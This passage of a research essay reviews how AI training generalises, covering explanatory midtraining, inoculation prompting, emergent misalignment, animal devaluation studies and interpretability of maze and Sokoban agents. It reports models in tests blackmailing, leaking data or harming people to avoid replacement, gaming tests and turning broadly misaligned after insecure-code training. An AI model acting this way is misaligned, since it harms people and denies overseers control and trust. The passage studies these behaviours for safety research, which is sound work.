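Armstrong and colleagues also trained a "prudent" agent that received no answer and pursued the average of the two candidates. It got the coin in 65.42% of levels. This counts as an improvement only because the designers wanted the coin, so it doesn't show correct generalisation without information about what people want. If the designers had wanted the agent to run to the end and leave coins alone, picking up more of them would have been a fault.

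### Describing a generalisation and judging it

Barnett's argument concerns which generalisation is correct, but we can describe how a system generalises without settling that. In the maze with coloured shapes, the agent goes to the yellow gem 89% of the time when the alternative is a red line, whatever the designers wanted. It has misgeneralised if they meant "find lines" and generalised well if they meant "find yellow things". They could change the verdict by changing their minds after the test, without altering any weight in the network. Brown and Young study goal generalisation this way. They predict which of two objects an agent will choose, and for most of their 276 pairs there is no right answer.

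In CoinRun, the training objective provides a standard for judging the agent, because the reward function gives nothing to an agent that misses the coin. A supporter of the historical view can therefore call missing the coin an error without asking the designers. For the gem and the red line, the training record supports neither choice, so the supporter faces the same difficulty as with the lamp and cell 5.

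Describing the agent as competent requires more than a list of its moves. Langosco and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent continues to act capably, and an agent is capable only with respect to some outcome. But an observer can supply that outcome by finding a goal that predicts the behaviour, such as collecting keys, so it doesn't have to be the designer's purpose or the training objective. Barnett's argument therefore establishes that judging how learned behaviour generalises requires a standard, and that training rewards often fail to provide one, but not that a description of the behaviour must include a purpose.

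A prediction of how a system will generalise depends on its training and biases. What people want matters to that prediction only if it has influenced the training. This can happen when an engineer chooses the examples, such as by moving the coin, or when a language model is trained on text explaining why a behaviour is desirable.

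## Whether the reason given for a behaviour changes what is learned

Nobody can explain to the CoinRun agent why it should collect coins, because its only inputs are images of the game. Language models learn from text, so their developers can include an explanation in the training data. They can put it in documents the model trains on before it learns the behaviour, in the replies it learns to imitate, or in the instructions that come with those replies. Since 2025, several research groups have varied the explanation while keeping the demonstrated behaviour the same or nearly the same, and measured what the model does with new inputs.

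### Two explanations for liking cream cheese

OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a document that describes how their models should behave, which OpenAI calls a Model Spec and Anthropic calls a constitution. Developers usually teach a model to follow such a document by fine-tuning it on conversations in which an assistant does what the document requires. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) argue in *Model Spec Midtraining* that this can fail because the conversations fit several ways of generalising, which is also how goal misgeneralisation arises. Between initial training and fine-tuning, they add a midtraining stage in which the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss what the Model Spec requires and why.

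Their simplest experiment used two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model. They fine-tuned both on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed preferences between cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences would suit someone who likes affordable things, someone who likes American things, or someone who has opinions about cheese but no broader values. Earlier, during midtraining, one copy had received documents explaining the preferences by affordability, and the other documents explaining them by pro-American values. In tests on other subjects, the first copy consistently preferred the more affordable items in art, transport and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

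The cheese conversations added to the effect of the documents. When Li and colleagues left out the conversations and fine-tuned other midtrained models only on general instructions, those models showed the two values less strongly. The mere presence of extra text also can't explain why one copy came to favour cheap things and the other American ones, because both copies received explanatory documents and identical fine-tuning.

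It is less clear whether the explanations worked because they gave reasons. A document that explains a liking for cream cheese by a concern for affordability also states a general preference, one that applies to art and transport. Stating that preference without mentioning cheese might have worked just as well.

### Explained rules and more detailed rules

Li and colleagues also tried midtraining on behaviour that matters for safety. In their test, a model works as a company's email agent, discovers from the messages that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data or putting an employee in danger. They wrote a specification that explains how fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that its ends justify its means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning conversations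 were much simpler than the test. Each was a single exchange, and none involved a company's email.

Midtraining and fine-tuning together reduced the rate of misaligned actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B, two open models. Neither stage alone reduced the rates nearly as much. Fine-tuning on conversations that included written-out reasoning, an alternative based on a method called deliberative alignment, left the rates at 48% and 14%.

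More demonstrations can partly replace the documents. Li and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000, and midtraining helped at every size. Without it, the models needed 10 to 60 times as much fine-tuning data to do about as well. But when Qwen3-32B had enough examples with written-out reasoning, it caught up with the midtrained version. Both had rates near zero, so a harder test might still show a difference between them.

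Two other researchers, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), retested the published Qwen3-32B models in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They measured an average rate of 4.3% with midtraining and 12.3% without it. The whole improvement came from less data leaking, which fell from 20.0% to 0% with midtraining, while the rate in a scenario that the researchers call murder rose from 4.7% to 8.7%. They then trained both models further on ordinary examples unrelated to the specification. At the worst point, the model without midtraining had lost 88% of its improvement over the original Qwen3-32B, and the midtrained model had lost 39%. They ran this comparison only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

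In the experiment most directly about reasons, Li and colleagues compared three specifications with the same five core rules. One gave only the rules, another explained the values behind each rule, and the third divided each rule into many subrules. They made the last two equally long, and both led to fewer misaligned actions than the rules alone. They also checked the models' written reasoning for "policy misuse", in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action.

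| Model | Bare rules | More detailed rules | Explained rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 20% | 12% | 2% |
| Qwen3 | 6% | 2% | 0% |

The two longer specifications were the same length, so the amount of text doesn't account for the advantage of the explanations. That advantage is large for Qwen2.5 but only two percentage points for Qwen3. The detailed rules also helped, so giving a reason isn't the only way to tell a model how far a behaviour should extend.

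### Refusals with and without reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports similar experiments by Anthropic on its own models. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes took harmful actions in fictional tests where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The researchers first generated thousands of similar scenarios and fine-tuned the model on transcripts in which the assistant did nothing wrong, but this had surprisingly little effect.

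The researchers then generated new transcripts with an added instruction, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and act transparently. They removed this instruction before training. The assistant behaved acceptably in both sets of transcripts but was more likely to discuss its ethics and values in the new ones. This discussion appeared in the reply itself because the researchers had turned off the model's separate reasoning.

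| Additional training data | Average rate of misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Transcripts without harmful actions | 15% |
| Similar transcripts with more discussion of values | About 3% |
| A larger set of these, about 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas, 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| The same kind of advice without a final rewrite | 19% |

The advice in the last two rows came from conversations in which the user, not the assistant, faced a dilemma. For instance, a user might be able to reach a reasonable goal by evading oversight, and the assistant would discuss what to do. These conversations are quite unlike a test in which the model itself can act, but 3 million tokens of advice had as much effect as 85 million tokens of transcripts that closely resembled the test. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on a broader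 automated assessment of misaligned behaviour.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. The figures for the two kinds of transcript support this fairly well, since the actions were acceptable in both. The effect of the final rewrite is harder to interpret, because Claude revised each reply to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, and this could have changed the advice as well as the reasons for it. The researchers also acknowledge that they cannot fully explain why several of their methods work.

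They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Together these reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Many of the stories narrated a character's thoughts to convey the reasons for its decisions, but the researchers say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have had the same effect. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits of the documents about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

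### The irrelevant sentence

De la Fuente and Conmy tried to reproduce the main lesson of this work with a behaviour that is trivial to measure. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 150 easy mathematics problems with worked solutions that each ended with the answer in a box. They wanted the model to box its answers to every kind of question, and tested it on requests such as gift ideas, food recommendations and technical help. In one version of the training data, every solution began with the statement that the assistant always puts its final answer in a box. In other versions, the opening sentence was unrelated to boxes.

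| Opening sentence in the training replies | Boxed answers outside mathematics |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| The assistant always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| The same, but with no training on the boxed answer itself | 97.4% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |
| "I always put my full effort into every question." | 44.5% |
| Other irrelevant sentences | 21.5–24.7% |

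The sentence about boxes states a policy without giving a reason for it. De la Fuente and Conmy accept that this makes it a deliberately weak stand-in for the explanations in the Anthropic work. They suggest that the model simply learns to write the sentence and then continues consistently with it. Two results support this. When they inserted the sentence at the start of a reply, the model became more likely to box its answer. Training on the sentence also worked even when the boxed answer contributed nothing to the loss. The sentence doesn't have to come first, since a similar model still boxed 95.6% of its answers after training on replies where the sentence appeared in any of the first five positions.

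The figure rose from 10.3% with no added sentence to 94.5% with the stated policy, but an irrelevant sentence that didn't mention boxes raised it to 62.5%, more than half of the same rise. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this, but they doubt that the sentence is neutral, because calling a request for gift ideas one of a "set of problems" may lead the model to treat it like a mathematics exercise. The other irrelevant sentences also raised the figure, but by less. The stated policy therefore adds between 32 and 73 percentage points, depending on which irrelevant sentence we compare it with.

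This result is a reason for some caution about the experiments with Claude. Adding reasons to a reply also changes its length and wording, and perhaps the type of task it resembles. Comparing these replies with ones that contain an equal amount of irrelevant discussion would help to isolate the effect of the reasons. The cheese experiment is less vulnerable to this objection, because extra text alone would not push one copy towards affordability and the other towards America.

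De la Fuente and Conmy came closer to such a comparison in an experiment on animal welfare. They trained models on replies that recommended the same actions for different reasons. One reply advised moving a harmless spider outdoors because it may have experiences that matter morally, while the matching reply gave the same advice because it avoids mess. An automated judge rated the models trained on moral reasons as showing more concern for animals on 200 new prompts. These models also gave normal answers to unrelated coding questions. But the judge scored expressions of concern, so a model could have scored higher by mentioning suffering more often, even if its practical advice was the same. In a similar experiment on self-preservation, the replies without first-person reasons still argued for keeping the system running, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasons.

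### Insecure code for a class

The reasons in all these experiments were meant to make a behaviour spread, but a reason can also be meant to keep one from spreading. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Jan Betley and others on what they call emergent misalignment. Betley's group fine-tuned a model to write insecure code for users who had asked for programming help but hadn't asked for anything insecure. In conversations that had nothing to do with code, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

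Betley's group also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code, but the users asked for it and gave a legitimate purpose, such as showing students what vulnerable code looks like. Neither control made a model broadly misaligned in the original tests. The researchers suggested that the insecure code no longer implied bad intentions once a user had asked for it for teaching. On this account, the model had learned something about the kind of assistant that would write such code in response to a given request.

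The two insecure datasets had identical outputs, so the outputs alone can't explain the difference between the resulting models. But the inputs differed, so a supporter of the purpose-free view can say that the models learned different mappings from different input-output pairs, and that the teaching purpose mattered only as part of the input text.

Later tests showed that the teaching control was less successful than it had seemed. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on it, and the resulting models gave almost no misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. When the researchers put the same questions in a prompt about preparing materials for a class, with a note that the answer was for legitimate purposes only, the rate of misaligned answers rose to 7.1%. One model, asked this way about gender roles, answered that women belong in the kitchen.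 Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either prompt, so the class prompt alone didn't cause the misaligned answers. In GPT-4o, the rate with the class prompt was only 0.3%.

### Asking for the unwanted trait

Two groups working at the same time developed the idea behind the teaching control into a general technique called inoculation prompting. Developers take training data that demonstrates an unwanted trait and add an instruction that asks for that trait. After training, they use the model without the instruction, and the trait appears much less often than if they had trained without it.

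In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the model later replied to other questions in English, often still in capitals. When they instead asked for capitals during training, the model later replied in Spanish with almost no capitals. In another test, half the training replies were in Spanish and half in French. Without an added instruction, the model later used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When the researchers added the Spanish instruction only to the prompts with Spanish replies, the model reliably replied in French.

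The same method reduced emergent misalignment. When the researchers added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts for insecure code, the model still wrote insecure code but gave far fewer misaligned answers to other questions. The instruction also worked with a dataset of cheating on tasks and with one of odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. A prompt that resembled a successful one but didn't mention any flaw in the code did not have this effect. Tan and colleagues therefore regard the teaching requests as a form of inoculation.

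They propose that an instruction works by making the trait less surprising. If the model already tends to speak Spanish when asked, Spanish replies produce little loss, and training has little reason to change how the model behaves in general. A constructed network with two weights illustrates this. It replies in Spanish with probability

1/(1 + e^−(b + cx)),

where x is 1 if the prompt contains an instruction and 0 if it doesn't. The weight b affects every reply, while c matters only when the instruction is present. At the start, b is −4, so the network speaks Spanish 2% of the time without an instruction. Gradient descent on Spanish replies raises b. If the instruction is present, it raises c by the same amount. We stop when b + cx reaches 6, which means a probability of 99.8% in the training situation.

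| Instruction during training | c at the start | b + cx during training | b at the end | Spanish without the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −4 to 6 | 6 | 99.8% |
| Irrelevant | 0 | −4 to 6 | 1 | 73% |
| "Speak Spanish" | 8 | 4 to 6 | −3 | 5% |

The last network began with a strong tendency to follow the instruction, so b had to rise by only 1. It still learned to speak Spanish 99.8% of the time when asked to. The example overstates how much irrelevant instructions help, since Tan and colleagues found that such instructions did little or nothing to reduce emergent misalignment.

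Tan and colleagues also tested this explanation by creating new associations. They first trained a model to reply in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". They then used these sentences as inoculation prompts. The Bob prompt worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish. The Alice prompt had a weaker effect than a direct instruction to use capitals, although the model had learned that association too.

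The second group, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), tested four other unwanted traits in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. For one, they trained a small model on programs written only to pass the test shown in the prompt. When the training prompts asked for such programs, the model later cheated less and wrote more correct solutions. With two of the four instructions they tried, it wrote more correct solutions than it had before training, even though all the training programs were cheats. They also reduced a model's habit of agreeing with users' wrong answers, its reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, and its rudeness in online arguments. Unrelated instructions, such as avoiding a particular programming language, worked much worse.

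In four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues examined, instructions that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally worked better as inoculation, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The fifth case doesn't fit the proposed mechanism well, because none of the instructions made that model cheat before training, yet several still inoculated it. The researchers think the model hadn't yet learned to follow instructions, which would explain why it didn't cheat but not why the inoculation worked. Small changes of wording also mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the habit of agreeing with users, but the same sentence beginning with "Respond" was much less effective.

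### Prompts that bring the trait back

An inoculated model can keep the unwanted trait and show it only in some contexts. Two 2025 papers reported signs of this. Tan and colleagues still got misaligned answers from inoculated models with certain prompts, and Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of the six models they tested more willing to misbehave on request.

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, measured the effect in a small Qwen model. They trained five versions on different kinds of bad advice, each time with the instruction to be malicious and evil. On average, 1.2% of the answers were misaligned when the models were tested with no instruction, and 48.1% when they were tested with the training instruction.

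Malicious answers are unsurprising when someone asks a model to be malicious, but more worrying when the prompt is harmless. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against insecure code with the same instruction and found that harmless prompts, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", also brought back misaligned answers. These prompts had no such effect on the original model or on models trained on secure code.

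They also trained GPT-4.1 on 90 innocent-looking facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. All the biographical questions asked for an unusual answer format. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when a question used this format. The researchers then added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training data. In nine of ten training runs, the resulting model almost never claimed to be Hitler when tested without the instruction, but did so nearly 100% of the time when they put it back. "When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought the claim back in up to 90% of replies, though it had no effect on some of the models. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters had a substantial effect. When they trained with a differently worded inoculation prompt,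 only prompts very close to it brought the claim back.

The source of the training replies matters too. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against giving obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. The training instruction later produced misaligned replies to other questions 21.6% of the time when another model had written the wrong answers, compared with 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. When GPT-4.1 wrote the answers, harmless or opposite prompts also had no observed effect. Training on a model's own replies also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

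A trait can depend on context in this way even when nobody has given a reason for it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for poisoned fish dishes and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions about making money or relieving boredom, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when they asked how to make money in the maritime industry, and 8.7% when they said they were bored on a fishing trip. The presence of fish distinguished the bad examples from the good ones without justifying the poison. The instruction to be evil and the request for teaching materials may work partly in the same way, as features of the input that accompany bad behaviour.

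The wording of a prompt is only a rough guide to whether it will bring a trait back. Kwon and colleagues compared it with the model's internal activity just before the reply. For misaligned answers in the smaller of their two models, the strength of the effect correlated at 0.89 with how closely this activity resembled the activity seen with the training examples, and at 0.67 with how closely the texts resembled each other. For capital letters, the correlations were 0.90 and −0.24. These correlations don't show that the internal similarity causes the trait to return.

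In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to create a context that ordinary prompts wouldn't resemble. They invented a new token for a "quarantine" mode and midtrained a model with 120 billion weights on documents explaining that AIs may behave unsafely in this mode, for research purposes, and behave well outside it. They then fine-tuned the model on risky financial, medical and sporting advice, with prompts that placed it in quarantine, and tested it without the token. It gave risky advice 21% of the time on average, compared with 49% for a model fine-tuned with the same prompts but not midtrained on the documents. For other misaligned behaviour, the rates were 17% and 41%. Without the documents, the prompts didn't reduce misalignment.

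Despite the barrier, prompts with a similar meaning to the training prompts brought back misaligned behaviour even without the token. The results also didn't carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion weights, and ordinary inoculation prompting did at least as well overall. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow the triggers in another way, by mixing inoculated bad examples with clean ones in the training data. The clean examples have varied prompts, including neutral ones, unrelated ones and ones that state the opposite of the inoculation prompt. In principle, this gives the model evidence that an unusual or similar-sounding prompt doesn't by itself call for the bad behaviour.

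### One set of demonstrations, several policies

These experiments are strong evidence that demonstrations don't describe what a model has learned. The two Llama models learned from the same cheese conversations, but one came to favour cheaper art and the other pro-American politics because of the documents they had trained on earlier. The conversations alone gave no basis for predicting this. O'Brien and colleagues' experiment supports the same conclusion, since the quarantine prompts reduced misalignment only after the model had trained on documents about what quarantine meant.

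A description of each resulting policy still doesn't have to include the reason. The documents caused the models to differ, much as the placement of the coins caused CoinRun agents to differ. After training, each model's weights determine its choices, and a short rule can predict many of them without mentioning the documents. One such rule is "usually chooses the more affordable item", which an observer could discover by comparing the model's choices with a list of prices. The rule is accurate whether the model values affordability, imitates a character who does, or has picked up a habit from the documents.

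On the historical view, the purpose of a behaviour depends on which effect training reinforced. Fine-tuning trained both models to reproduce the same replies about cheese, so it gave their preferences the same function. Midtraining differed, but it rewarded the models for predicting text about affordability or America, and neither model made anything more affordable during training. A supporter of this view could say that the documents gave each model a different disposition, which fine-tuning then strengthened. This is a plausible account of the causes, but training still selected for matching text, which doesn't distinguish a purpose of saving money from one of supporting America.

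Knowing the stated reason can still help someone predict a model's behaviour before testing it. The reasons in the documents would have led to the right predictions for the Llama models, but the reason given in the training data would have led to a wrong one for the GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code for teaching. The users in that data had a legitimate purpose, which suggests that the models should be harmless when helping with a class. However, a prompt about class materials raised their rate of misaligned answers from almost zero to 7.1%. The description "sometimes gives misaligned answers when the prompt resembles its training data" mentions no purpose, and it fits these models more accurately than the stated reason does.

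## Whether a purpose can be found inside the model

Systems with the same policy can work differently inside. In the five-cell example, a table agent that looks up its moves and a planning agent that works them out can both go to the lamp every time. Suppose the planning agent stores the lamp's cell number. With the lamp in cell 5, both agents move right from cells 2, 3 and 4. If an engineer overwrites the planning agent's stored 5 with a 1, it moves left from all three cells, even though the lamp is still in cell 5. To get the same moves from the table agent, the engineer would have to change three entries.

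This difference between the agents doesn't depend on how an observer describes them. It suggests that for a purpose to be a fact about a system, something inside the system has to represent an outcome, and that representation has to help cause the system's choices. Changing the representation should then redirect the system towards another outcome, not just make it behave erratically.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, distinguishes behaviour from mechanism. It describes people as behaviourally honest if their statements are usually true, but mechanistically honest only if they also care about being truthful. By analogy, a system is mechanistically goal-directed if we can separate it into a fairly compact goal and a process that pursues the goal. The post conjectures that, under certain assumptions, systems that behave as if they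 had a goal will also have this structure. It leaves open whether a large collection of rules of thumb could do as well.

Long before anyone could edit a network, psychologists studied the same question in animals by changing how much an animal valued the outcome of its behaviour.

### Food that makes rats ill

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food. The rats also received another type of food that didn't depend on pressing. The researchers then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and a control group an aversion to the other food. When the rats could press the lever again but received no food, the first group pressed less than the control group. Since both groups had acquired aversions of similar strength, the difference depended on which food the lever had produced.

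*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes a common way to create the aversion, which is to pair the food with an injection that makes the rat ill. This happens away from the lever, and the final test includes no food, so pressing never has a bad result that could teach the rat to stop. The rat learned separately that pressing produces this food and that this food is now unpleasant, and it has to combine the two to press less.

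Christopher Adams later found that more training could remove the effect. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, rats respond to the devaluation after moderate training but not after extensive training. An extensively trained rat may keep pressing for food it would refuse if offered. Psychologists call this a habit, and call the moderately trained rat's pressing a goal-directed action.

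We can predict the habit without mentioning food. The rule "presses when it is in the box with the lever" covers the rat's behaviour before and after the illness. That rule fails for a moderately trained rat, and so does any rule based only on the past results of pressing, because those results were the same for the rats that pressed less and the rats that didn't. To predict what a moderately trained rat will do, we need to know what pressing produces and whether the rat still wants it. A complete mapping from histories to presses could avoid this, because the illness is part of the rat's input, but a short rule that predicts the change for any type of food still has to mention the outcome.

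Whether behaviour becomes a habit depends on more than the amount of training. In one of Bouton's experiments, rats could earn food only during a 30-second tone. Their pressing was still goal-directed after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, although about 360 can create a habit when there is no tone. The researchers then compared rats that earned food during every tone with rats that earned it during only half of them, keeping the total number of rewarded presses equal. Only the rats with the predictable reward formed a habit. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to what they are doing once its result is certain.

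An unexpected reward or a change of surroundings can also reverse a habit, making the animal sensitive to the outcome's value again. A rat that fails the test may therefore still have learned what the lever produces. A behaviour can be partly habitual, too. *minor action puzzle*, a set of lecture slides, quotes Anthony Dickinson's later remark that some pressing continued after the devaluation even in rats whose pressing was mostly goal-directed.

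Experimenters can also misclassify an action if they don't reduce the value of the outcome enough, as Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation*. A person who still quite likes the reward may go on working for it, and the experimenter may mistake this for a habit. Evidence from people is less clear than evidence from rats. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) reported five failed attempts to induce habits in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*.

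### Devaluing an outcome for a network

The test could also separate artificial learners. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* simulates the rat experiment with an agent that earns a reward of 1 by pressing a lever and then entering the place where food arrives. After training, the food's value changes to −1. Suppose each attempt is a separate round, doing nothing earns 0, and γ is 0.9. A learner that uses DQN's rule will estimate the value of pressing as 0.9. If the food is devalued away from the lever, that estimate stays at 0.9, because the rule changes it only after a press. A model-based learner predicts that pressing leads to food and uses the food's new value to calculate 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9, so it stops pressing at once. Before the devaluation, the two learners would have behaved identically.

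To apply the test to a trained network, engineers need to change the value of an outcome without rewarding or punishing the behaviour itself. They could supply news of the change as input to a network with memory, or fine-tune a language model on it. Suppose a language model has learned to look up prices in a certain database before it answers questions about shopping. The engineers fine-tune one copy on reports that this database is full of errors, and another copy on reports that a database the model never uses is full of errors. The reports don't mention looking anything up. The engineers then count how often each copy tries to consult the usual database, but return no prices, so that neither copy can learn from the results.

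If the first copy makes fewer attempts, its behaviour depends on how accurate it expects the results to be. If both copies make the same number, looking things up may be a habit, or the documents may have been unconvincing. The engineers should check separately whether the first copy now describes the database as unreliable. They could also use a reversible change, as researchers do with mice. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, each mouse spent 45 minutes before one test drinking the flavour it had worked for, and before another test drinking a different flavour. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking their fill of the flavour that pressing produced.

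Højmark and colleagues used a similar design, training two copies of a model on contrasting documents about graders. The documents changed which behaviour a grader would approve of, but they didn't make approval worthless. The results therefore show that the model's choices depend on what it has learned about graders. A devaluation test would more directly address whether it acts in order to get their approval.

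The agent that collected keys shows that a failed test can be ambiguous. It kept collecting keys when there were too few chests to use them on, so the value of opening chests did not control this behaviour. It might have had a habit of moving towards keys. Or it might have represented having keys as an outcome and acted to bring that about, in which case its behaviour was habitual with respect to chests but goal-directed with respect to keys. To find out which, researchers would have to change what happens when it reaches a key, or look inside the network.

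### Moving the cheese inside a network

Researchers can record the activity of every unit in a network, replace any part of that activity, and run the network again on the same input, all of which would be very difficult to do with a rat. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) did this with a maze-solving agent trained by Langosco and colleagues, in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent went to it in some mazes and towards the top right corner in others.

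The researchers first checked whether they could predict from the maze whether the agent would go to the cheese or the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the two diverged, a rule based on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. Always predicting that the agent would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese affected the agent's choice even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps to reach it. An agent that simply chose the shorter route would have ignored the straight-line distance.

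They then examined the network's activity about halfway between its input and its output, where it has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze, so there are 32,768 numbers in all. They looked at the grids and found 11 channels whose activity followed the position of the cheese.

To test whether the network used these channels, the researchers replaced the channels' activity with activity from another maze. Across 200 mazes, the most likely move where the paths diverged changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different position in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same position. The channels therefore affected the agent's choices largely, though not entirely, through the cheese's position.

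The researchers also raised a single number in one channel to 5.5, at a grid point they chose. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured this by averaging the probabilities of the moves on the direct route to each square, in a way that makes long and short routes comparable. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares without cheese, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. If every move on a ten-step route had these probabilities, the agent would complete the route without a detour 1.3% of the time in the first case and 2.6% in the second. Putting cheese on a square worked better than either edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese. The edits worked less well for squares far from the path to the top right corner.

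This is strong evidence that the network represents the cheese's position and uses it, but weaker evidence that it represents reaching the cheese as an outcome. If we hold ice against a thermostat's sensor, the heating turns on because we have changed the temperature it registers, while its setting stays the same. The edits to the maze network may similarly make it register cheese where there is none. We would see the same moves if the network wanted to get to the edited square, if it wanted cheese and took the edited square to contain some, or if it moved towards cheese that it registered nearby. The last explanation needn't refer to an outcome.

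Another experiment also leaves it unclear whether the intervention changed the agent's goal or its perception of the cheese. Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activity in a maze with cheese and again without it, then subtracted the difference from the activity in later runs. The agent became much less likely to go to the cheese, but they report that this often had the same effect as stopping the network from perceiving the cheese. Adding the difference didn't make the agent more likely to seek cheese, as we might expect if the difference represented how much the agent wanted cheese. A clearer test of a goal would leave the network's record of the cheese's position intact and change only whether the agent went there.

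### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

A representation of something that hasn't happened yet would be better evidence of an outcome. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for one in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

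The agent's training was model-free, so no part of the system was built to predict what its moves would do. But the network has a memory and runs three rounds of internal computation before each move. Earlier researchers had found that such agents solve more puzzles if they get extra time before they start. This looks like planning but could have other causes. Bush and colleagues counted the agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and used them to choose its moves.

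They first looked for two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never", and both depend on moves the agent has yet to make. The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of a network's activity, to predict these answers from the 32 numbers the network stores for each square. A probe with only 160 weights did far better than one that received the same square of the visible board. This suggests that the network had already computed the answers and the probe only extracted them.

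The decoded arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues tracked how these routes developed over successive rounds of computation. Some grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and several could grow at once. In some puzzles, a short route appeared first and a longer one replaced it when a wall or another box made the short one unworkable. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the arrows better predicted what it did afterwards.

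To check that the agent used these plans, the researchers built puzzles with a short solution, which the agent normally took, and a long one. During play, they added the pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. The table gives the success rates in 200 puzzles of each type, with edits at each of the network's three layers. For comparison, they also made edits of similar size using patterns from untrained probes.

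| Layer | Agent's route, probe pattern | Agent's route, random pattern | Box's route, probe pattern | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random patterns varied greatly between sets, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. Even so, there is good evidence that the decoded plans help to cause the agent's moves, especially for the agent's own route. Versions of the network saved during the first 50 million steps of training also support this, because the ability to benefit from extra time developed along with the representations that the probes detected.

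These edits stopped the agent from taking the short route, but it still got the boxes onto the targets another way. This could be predicted from the description "it is trying to put boxes on targets", but not from "it pushes each box along the shortest route". The study didn't isolate a representation of the finished puzzle that researchers could replace with a different outcome, such as boxes in the corners. It is therefore stronger evidence that the agent evaluates future events than that it has a separate goal someone could change.

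Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Pac-Man game and in a network of a different type. They leave open whether networks whose design doesn't suit such grids can learn to plan in less orderly environments. Their work matters for the argument about reward because model-free training produced a system that looks ahead. We therefore can't infer from the learning rule whether the resulting policy will respond only to its present situation.

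### Classifiers for sparse and dense training

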